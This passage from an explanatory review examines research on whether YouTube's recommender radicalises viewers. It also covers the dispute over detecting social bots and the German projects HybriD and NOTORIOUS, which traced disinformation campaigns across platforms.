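Some studies in the review suggest that the changes had an effect. Chaslot and two colleagues tracked recommendations over time and found that conspiracy videos became less common, though someone who started with one still tended to be recommended more. In a 2017 study, Song and Gruzd found that anti-vaccine videos led to others of the same kind. In a 2020 study, however, they and a colleague found that YouTube recommended more pro-vaccine than anti-vaccine videos. Serrato's 2018 finding may therefore have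 been right at the time but may no longer hold.

### Separating the viewer from the recommender

People who watch extreme videos get extreme recommendations, but they might have found such videos anyway. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of recommendations from that of viewers' own choices. They took the viewing histories of 125 real US users from 2021 and 2022, deliberately including many who watched far-right channels. For each user, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos the user had actually watched, while the other three followed recommendations. Of those three, one took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one took a random suggestion from the sidebar and one took a random suggestion from the homepage.

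On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real users had watched. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. The top sidebar suggestion, roughly what autoplay would play, was more moderate than the rest of the sidebar, and partisanship did not increase as the accounts kept watching. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

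This is the best evidence against a general rabbit hole, at least since 2019. It does not show what these people would have watched without any recommendations, because their real histories included recommended videos they had clicked on, and earlier recommendations may have shaped their tastes.

Other audits with automated accounts do find some drift. According to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 such accounts and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content. In the Haroon group's work, average extremity rose only slightly as an account followed more recommendations. Researchers also disagree on the direction of any political bias. Brown and colleagues found that recommendations leaned to the centre-right for all users, while a 360-bot audit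 is titled *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*.

### Autoplay in the French election campaign

A French audit comes closest to testing autoplay on real political content. *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, by Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), reports on more than 12,000 sessions run between January and April 2022, before the first round of the presidential election. Each automated viewer started with no history, opened a random video from YouTube's French news section and let autoplay choose the next four. The researchers recorded 1.31 million recommendations.

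Over the five steps, recommendations for press, radio, television and online news outlets fell by 28.6 percent, while those for creators native to YouTube rose by 27.5 percent. So autoplay led away from professional journalism, although at the end the news outlets together still had more than twice as many recommendations as the creators.

The far left and far right accounted for nearly all the videos by politicians from the first step. Their share increased only slightly after that, which does not fit a rabbit hole effect. Figeac and colleagues call this a bias in the system but concede that they cannot tell whether it simply reflects what was on YouTube. Of the 1,000 sources they classified, only five belonged to the moderate left and two to the centre. The far-left group included Jean-Luc Mélenchon, one of the main candidates. Their totals also need some caution, because they report more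 recommendations for far-left politicians alone than their figures allow for all YouTube-native creators, a category that includes politicians.

### Unwanted suggestions

None of these audits measured whether a suggestion suited the viewer, which was Stöcker and Preuss's original concern. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, has tested this with small numbers of accounts. For ISD's *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2024), researchers gave the accounts an interest such as gaming or family vlogs and then, according to WSOC-TV, let them run on autoplay for about a month. YouTube showed them many videos unrelated to their interests, and young users' accounts received some about self-harm and suicide. ISD's *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* describes a two-week test with three accounts, in which only about half of the recommendations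 were on the chosen topic. Most of the rest covered ordinary subjects such as hobbies and celebrities, so a poor match is usually harmless.

For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report*, volunteers from 91 countries flagged 3,362 videos they regretted watching between July 2020 and May 2021. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, blamed the algorithm because 71 percent of the reports concerned recommended videos. But if recommendations account for 70 percent of watch time, as the YouTube executive said, recommended videos would make up about that share of reports even if they were no worse than others. This comparison is rough because watch time doesn't measure the number of videos watched.

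### Subscriptions, demand and supply

The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips proposed a different explanation, that some people want extreme videos and creators supply them. Data on real viewers fit this fairly well. Yesilada and Lewandowsky describe a study in which Chen and colleagues (2021) used a browser plug-in to record what people watched and what YouTube recommended to them. In that study, 9.2 percent of participants watched a video from an extremist channel. About 90 percent of the views of extremist and related "alternative" channels came from people who had scored high on a measure of racial resentment. YouTube did recommend more such videos to those who watched them.

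Later work by the same group, summarised by Liu and colleagues, found that viewers of extreme videos tended to subscribe to the channels that published them. Another study found that people often reached political videos through links on other websites. A subscription is good evidence of demand, but it does not show how the subscriber first found the channel, and a recommendation may have helped.

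Liu and colleagues ran four experiments, with 8,883 participants in total, to test whether slanted recommendations change opinions. They built a copy of YouTube's interface, and in three of the experiments people watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some participants got three suggestions from the same political side and one from the other, while the rest got two from each. In the fourth experiment, participants watched sequences that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

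The slanted system changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The first video, which the researchers assigned at random, did affect moderates' opinions, so the experiments could detect some changes. However, sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from years of viewing or effects on a small, susceptible group.

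Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, followed people for longer, surveying 1,100 US adults in August 2021 and again a year later. The surveys asked, among other things, whether people would support a group that sometimes used violence for their cause. They then compared the YouTube histories of 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with those of 286 whose views had stayed about the same. The videos the first group watched contained 6.8 percent more angry language and 13 percent more language of grievance. That group's exposure to both fell over the year, which again does not fit the idea that YouTube leads viewers to increasingly extreme videos.

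The difference was larger in what the channels published. Channels that the more extreme group particularly favoured used 39.8 percent more angry language than other channels. Of these favoured channels, 70 percent were news channels, including CNN, Fox and MSNBC. Changes in how much angry language they used helped to predict what the group watched about three days later, and the reverse was also true. For most other kinds of language, any influence seemed to run only from the channels to these viewers.

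These time patterns do not establish cause. Chandio and Nithyanand reported whichever time lag gave the strongest result, which makes chance findings more likely, and they had no record of what YouTube recommended. Angry viewers may have found angry channels through recommendations or subscriptions, or both viewers and channels may have been reacting to the same news.

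## How disinformation campaigns and social bots are traced across platforms

A social bot is a social media account run partly or wholly by software that behaves like a person. If a recommender system learns from clicks and shares, enough bots could in principle use fake ones to raise the ranking of a post that no human cares about. Stöcker mentions this possibility in his 2020 chapter but says bots are beyond its scope.

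Stöcker's co-author Preuss has published on bots, but not with him. *Relevant Publications*, a list from the Münster research group ERCIS, includes a 2022 paper on bots by Preuss, the information systems researcher Christian Grimme and three others, but nothing by Stöcker. Stöcker's own link to the field is as an organiser. In 2019 he chaired MISDOOM, a Hamburg symposium on disinformation in open online media, with Grimme and the communication researcher Thorsten Quandt. The three later led the research project HybriD.

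### The dispute over detecting bots

In December 2018, German media reported that bots had written 28 percent of the tweets in the debate about the UN migration pact. The figure came from an unpublished study by a Berlin company, Botswatch, which refused to name any of the accounts. Florian Gallwitz, a computer scientist in Nuremberg, then spent more than a year looking for bots, partly with the data journalist Michael Kreil. In *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“* ("Statement on social bots"), Gallwitz (2020) reports that he found none anywhere in the world.

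He strongly criticises the methods used to identify bots. Some researchers count every account with more than 50 tweets a day as a bot, although many people tweet more than that, including a member of the German parliament. Others rely on Botometer, a program that estimates how automated an account is. When Gallwitz and Kreil tried to reproduce a study of the German parties' Twitter followers, Botometer classed 270,000 of 520,000 accounts as bots. They checked a representative sample of 109 of these by hand, and none looked even remotely automated. Botometer also failed to detect an account that automatically tweets the chimes of Big Ben.

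The sample discredits the figure of 270,000, but it cannot show that there were no bots. If 2.7 percent of the flagged accounts, or about 7,300, had been bots, a random sample of 109 would still have missed all of them about one time in 20. Gallwitz goes far beyond his evidence when he concludes that social bots do not exist on Twitter at all and compares belief in them to the "chemtrail" conspiracy theory.

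He also recognised humans by their irony and their sensible comments on the day's news. That was a reasonable test in February 2020, when chatbots could not hold a political discussion. Today's language models can, so an account that passes the test may still be automated.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Gallwitz counts an account as a bot only if it interacts automatically with users, poses as a real person and tries to manipulate opinion. He therefore excludes a network of about 70 fake accounts that praised homeopathy in identical phrases, because they apparently never interacted automatically with real users. A looser definition would include them if software did some of the posting. Gregor Wiedemann of the Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI), a media research institute in Hamburg, found no agreed definition in the literature. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Glossary Entry on “Social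 Bots”* (2025), published findings range from bots producing a quarter of all election posts on a platform to there being no bots at all.

In 2023 Stefano Cresci, who has published with Preuss and Grimme, and other bot researchers conceded some of the criticism. They wrote that hyped results and misconceptions had damaged the field, but that its opponents had also used fallacious arguments.

Later events also make Gallwitz's complete denial hard to defend. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany Targeted by the Pro-Russian Disinformation Campaign “Doppelgänger”* describes a campaign that began in 2022 and used hundreds of thousands of inauthentic accounts and dozens of cloned news websites. People can run fake accounts by hand, but Euromaidan Press' *Russia behind massive disinformation campaign to undermine support for Ukraine in Germany* (2024), which relays reporting by *Der Spiegel*,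 describes large groups of accounts on X that posted at roughly the same time and pace. Ministry analysts took this as a sign of full automation. These would be crude bots that publish messages without conversing. The number of accounts also does not show how many people read the messages.

### HybriD: looking for campaigns instead of bots

In the title of a 2018 paper, Grimme and two colleagues asked whether it is sufficient to detect social bots. HybriD's founders assumed that it is not, and wanted to detect what they called hybrid campaigns, which combine fake accounts, automation and human control. The project had a budget of 2.24 million euros, of which the federal research ministry paid almost two million, according to the University of Münster's *2 million euros for BMBF project “HybriD”* (2021). It ran from October 2021 to March 2025, six months longer than planned.

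The plan was for software to search streams of posts for unusual patterns over time, such as many accounts suddenly spreading the same message. According to the University of Münster's *HybriD*, experts would then judge whether a campaign was behind the pattern, and the tool would learn from their verdicts. Experts are needed because a goal in a World Cup final, for example, also makes thousands of people post the same thing at once.

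This approach avoids much of the bot dispute, since it matters less whether a person or a program runs each account. But coordination does not prove deception. Gallwitz describes how observers mistook many new Twitter accounts for bots during the fall of the Bolivian president Evo Morales in 2019. Morales's opponents had been circulating instructions on Facebook for opening a Twitter account to reach an international audience. A detector of unusual patterns would presumably have flagged these accounts too.

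The Berlin company complexium built the technical side. Its final report to the funder, *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, lists programs that collect posts from Twitter, Telegram and Reddit, and later from 4chan, Mastodon, Discord, Instagram and others. The company could trace images and videos on Telegram back to where they first appeared. A language model sorted posts by place and type of event, and an interactive display showed how narratives spread between platforms.

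HybriD produced a working demonstrator, but complexium gives no evidence of how well it detects campaigns. The company writes that the language model made the analysis much more precise, though it gives no error rate and names no campaign that the system discovered. It also used the work to develop a commercial "activism monitor" for corporate security departments. This use is rather different from protecting public debate, so distinguishing deceptive campaigns from ordinary protests becomes more important.

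### NOTORIOUS: from 3.3 million posts to 38 clusters

Stöcker coordinated NOTORIOUS, which also ran from October 2021 to March 2025 with funding from the research ministry. His partners were HBI, which built the technical tools, and the German branch of the research organisation ISD. They began by studying celebrities. *The Role of Celebrities in Disinformation Campaigns*, a paper from the project, argues that celebrities who spread disinformation increasingly devalue journalists' role as gatekeepers. Celebrities also tend to use several platforms, so following them might show how a story moves from one to another. An early pilot study followed a group of rappers who spread conspiracy theories.

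The largest case study became one about climate, which Börgmann, Hammer and colleagues (2025), in *Destruktive Diskurse* ("Destructive discourses"), describe. Stöcker is not one of its authors, but he summarises the work in the project's final report. The method had six steps:

1. The researchers used climate keywords to collect 3.3 million posts from Facebook, Instagram, Telegram and Twitter, dating from 2019 to 2023.
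2. Language models turned each post into an embedding.
3. Software linked any two posts whose embeddings were similar enough.
4. A program called Infomap divided the resulting network into clusters of closely linked posts, with smaller clusters inside larger ones.
5. Software compared the posts with false claims recorded in fact-check databases.
6. Researchers chose some clusters and coded their posts by hand.

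Suppose software links two posts if their score, calculated as in the earlier example of a user and two videos, is at least 0.9. Three invented posts have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.28, 0.96). Posts one and two score 0.96, and posts two and three score about 0.94, so the software links both pairs. Posts one and three score only 0.80, but all three can still end up in the same cluster because post two connects them.

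Unlike a keyword search, this method can place "they will lock us in our homes for the climate" near "climate lockdown", even though the wording differs. It may also place a post debunking the climate lockdown there, so the researchers still had to read the posts.

They could not read all 3.3 million, so they looked for indicators that a cluster was likely to contain false or misleading claims. Stöcker's final report, *Schlussbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis Verbundprojekt NOTORIOUS*, lists three: similarity to claims in the fact-check databases, the presence of accounts from an ISD list of far-right actors, and a high share of posts from Telegram. Börgmann and colleagues count a random sample as a fourth, but it selects clusters without using any indicator. They call only the similarity to known claims and the far-right accounts effective. Stöcker also describes these two as robust, but he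 later includes the Telegram share in a list of early-warning signs.

The researchers selected 38 clusters of posts for quantitative analysis, then analysed the narratives in 19 of them in more depth. The 38 clusters contain 1,484 posts, or about 0.04 percent of the collection. Stöcker writes that the analysis "identified" 38 clusters, which could wrongly suggest that the whole climate debate consisted of 38 topics.

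### What the climate posts contained

The researchers sorted the narratives into four types:

- Climate change denial openly disputes the scientific facts.
- Climate scepticism casts doubt on data and institutions.
- Delay narratives accept that there is a problem but justify doing nothing about it.
- Personal attacks try to discredit scientists and activists.

Personal attacks made up 40.7 percent of the narratives and arguments for delay 21.9 percent. But an insult need not contain a false claim, and a delay argument such as "this is too expensive for ordinary people" may be a fair political opinion. The figures therefore describe hostile and obstructive talk about climate policy better than disinformation. The project could rarely separate disinformation from misinformation, because researchers cannot see an author's intent. Stöcker's team generally assumed intent only when accounts with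 a large reach made misleading claims repeatedly and systematically.

Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they choose clusters partly because far-right accounts or Telegram posts are common in them, since they will then tend to find that the far right and Telegram matter. Only the clusters from the random sample avoid this problem, so they would be the best test of the indicators. The Hamburg team did examine the most-shared posts in the data separately and found that the same narrative types fitted them. Wiedemann's work on party accounts also provides some support for the role of the far right. Leibniz-HBI's *The Climate Discourse on Social Media* reports that he found repeated, systematic climate scepticism mainly in accounts of the far-right party AfD, though users expressed a lot of it under other parties' tweets as well.

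Stöcker's team also applied the method to tweets from before and after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The share of suspicious posts rose, but they found no clear sign that the takeover had caused an immediate or drastic change. *Climate Denial Rises on Musk's Twitter*, by CAAD, a coalition that campaigns against climate disinformation, reports a rise from 30,000 to 110,000 climate-denial tweets a week, but dates it from July 2022, three months before Musk took over. Neither finding rules out a slower effect, and NOTORIOUS began to lose its access to Twitter only about three months after the sale.

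### The "Biolabs" story and the Reichsbürger raids

Two smaller case studies relied more on reading posts and identifying accounts. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a story spread that the United States was running secret biological weapons laboratories there. In *#Biolabs*, Ziock, Stegers and Stöcker (2025) traced the story through German-language social media and into the German parliament and civil society. Pro-Russian bloggers promoted it, media figures amplified it, and the Russian state made it part of its official justification for the war. This is the project's clearest case of disinformation in the strict sense, though many Germans who repeated the story may have believed it.

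On 7 December 2022, German police raided a group suspected of planning a coup. Its members belonged to the Reichsbürger movement, which denies that the Federal Republic is a legitimate state. The group, which called itself Patriotische Union, wanted to make the businessman Heinrich XIII Prinz Reuß head of state. Stöcker's final report wrongly calls it "Gruppe S", a different far-right group whose suspected members were arrested in February 2020. *„Vergreiste Verwirrte”, „Medienspektakel” und „Operetten-Putsch”*, a case study by Stegers, Ziock and Stöcker (2024), uses the right name, but its subtitle misdates the raid to 7 February.

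Stegers and colleagues collected posts from 6 to 15 December and examined the 100 most shared on Facebook and the 100 most shared on Twitter. They found false, misleading or deflecting narratives in 59 percent of the Facebook posts and 38 percent of the Twitter posts. The most common narrative portrayed the suspects as harmless pensioners, a "Rollator gang" with walking frames. Other posts called the raid a publicity stunt, or a distraction from a killing by an asylum seeker in the town of Illerkirchberg. Some stressed how few weapons the police had found, although the police had seized 382 firearms, 138 of them capable of firing live ammunition.

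Stegers and colleagues include deflection in the 59 percent, and deflection usually involves no explicit falsehood. As with the climate posts, the figure is therefore not the share of false posts. Mocking the suspects' age, for example, expresses an opinion, unlike a claim about the number of weapons, which can be wrong.

As expected, AfD politicians and "alternative media", outlets that present themselves as a counterweight to the mainstream press, were prominent among those who spread the narratives. To find less obvious spreaders, the Hamburg team also compiled the accounts of people who appeared on political television talk shows. In its case studies, the team found no previously unsuspected opinion leader acting as a "disinformation influencer". Börgmann and colleagues attribute much of the misleading climate material to private individuals, pseudonymous accounts, accounts that mainly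 share other people's posts, and party accounts. The case studies therefore gave little support to the idea that celebrities outside circles already known for disinformation are central to its spread.

### Do the shares show what the ranking did?

Stöcker writes in the final report that the Reichsbürger findings support earlier observations that the platforms' structural mechanisms tend to reward such content. This would fit his argument about ranking by engagement, but share counts are weak evidence for it. A post shown to 100,000 people gets 1,000 shares if 1 percent of them share it, and a post shown to 20,000 people gets the same number if 5 percent do. The first post may have been favoured by the ranking, while the second did well because its readers liked it. Stegers and colleagues treat shares as a sign of users' active approval.

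They also lack a baseline. If 59 percent of all Facebook posts about the raid contained these narratives, finding them in 59 percent of the most-shared posts would not show an advantage. A fairer test would compare posts with and without them from accounts with similar numbers of followers. Even that would not isolate the effect of the ranking because the researchers, as with the Merkel articles, did not know how often the platform displayed each post.

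On Instagram, established news media dominated the most successful posts. This might reflect a difference between the platforms, but Instagram did not publish share counts, so the researchers had to measure success by likes, and people may like a sober news report but share an angry one. The platforms also have different users.

Stöcker's remark is easier to defend if "structural mechanisms" includes the share button itself, which spreads posts whatever the ranking does.

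### Access to platform data

At first, NOTORIOUS collected tweets through Twitter's Academic API, which gave researchers generous access. From February 2023, new rules and prices made academic use very difficult. The team kept analysing the tweets it already had and focused more on Telegram. Stöcker writes that this made up for the loss. That may be true for tracking far-right narratives, but Telegram channels show subscribers posts in chronological order, so researchers can learn little from them about what an engagement ranking promotes.

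The partners had also planned to simulate how individual users spread disinformation, but they dropped the simulations. Stöcker explains that they had shifted their effort to the similarity networks and no longer needed simulations. He considers the goal of modelling the spread achieved, which somewhat overstates the result, because a network of similar posts doesn't show who influenced whom.

The Digital Services Act now gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms. One is to ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and share counts. To qualify, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and study risks to society in the EU. Enforcement has been slow. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for breaches that included failing to give researchers access to public data.

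To get internal data, researchers must belong to a research organisation and get approval from a national regulator, which then sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data or if releasing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. This route could give researchers a record of how often a recommender system displayed each post, which the Reichsbürger study lacked. The detailed rules took effect seven months after NOTORIOUS ended. Neither route covered Telegram during the project, because the EU had not designated it as one of the largest platforms.
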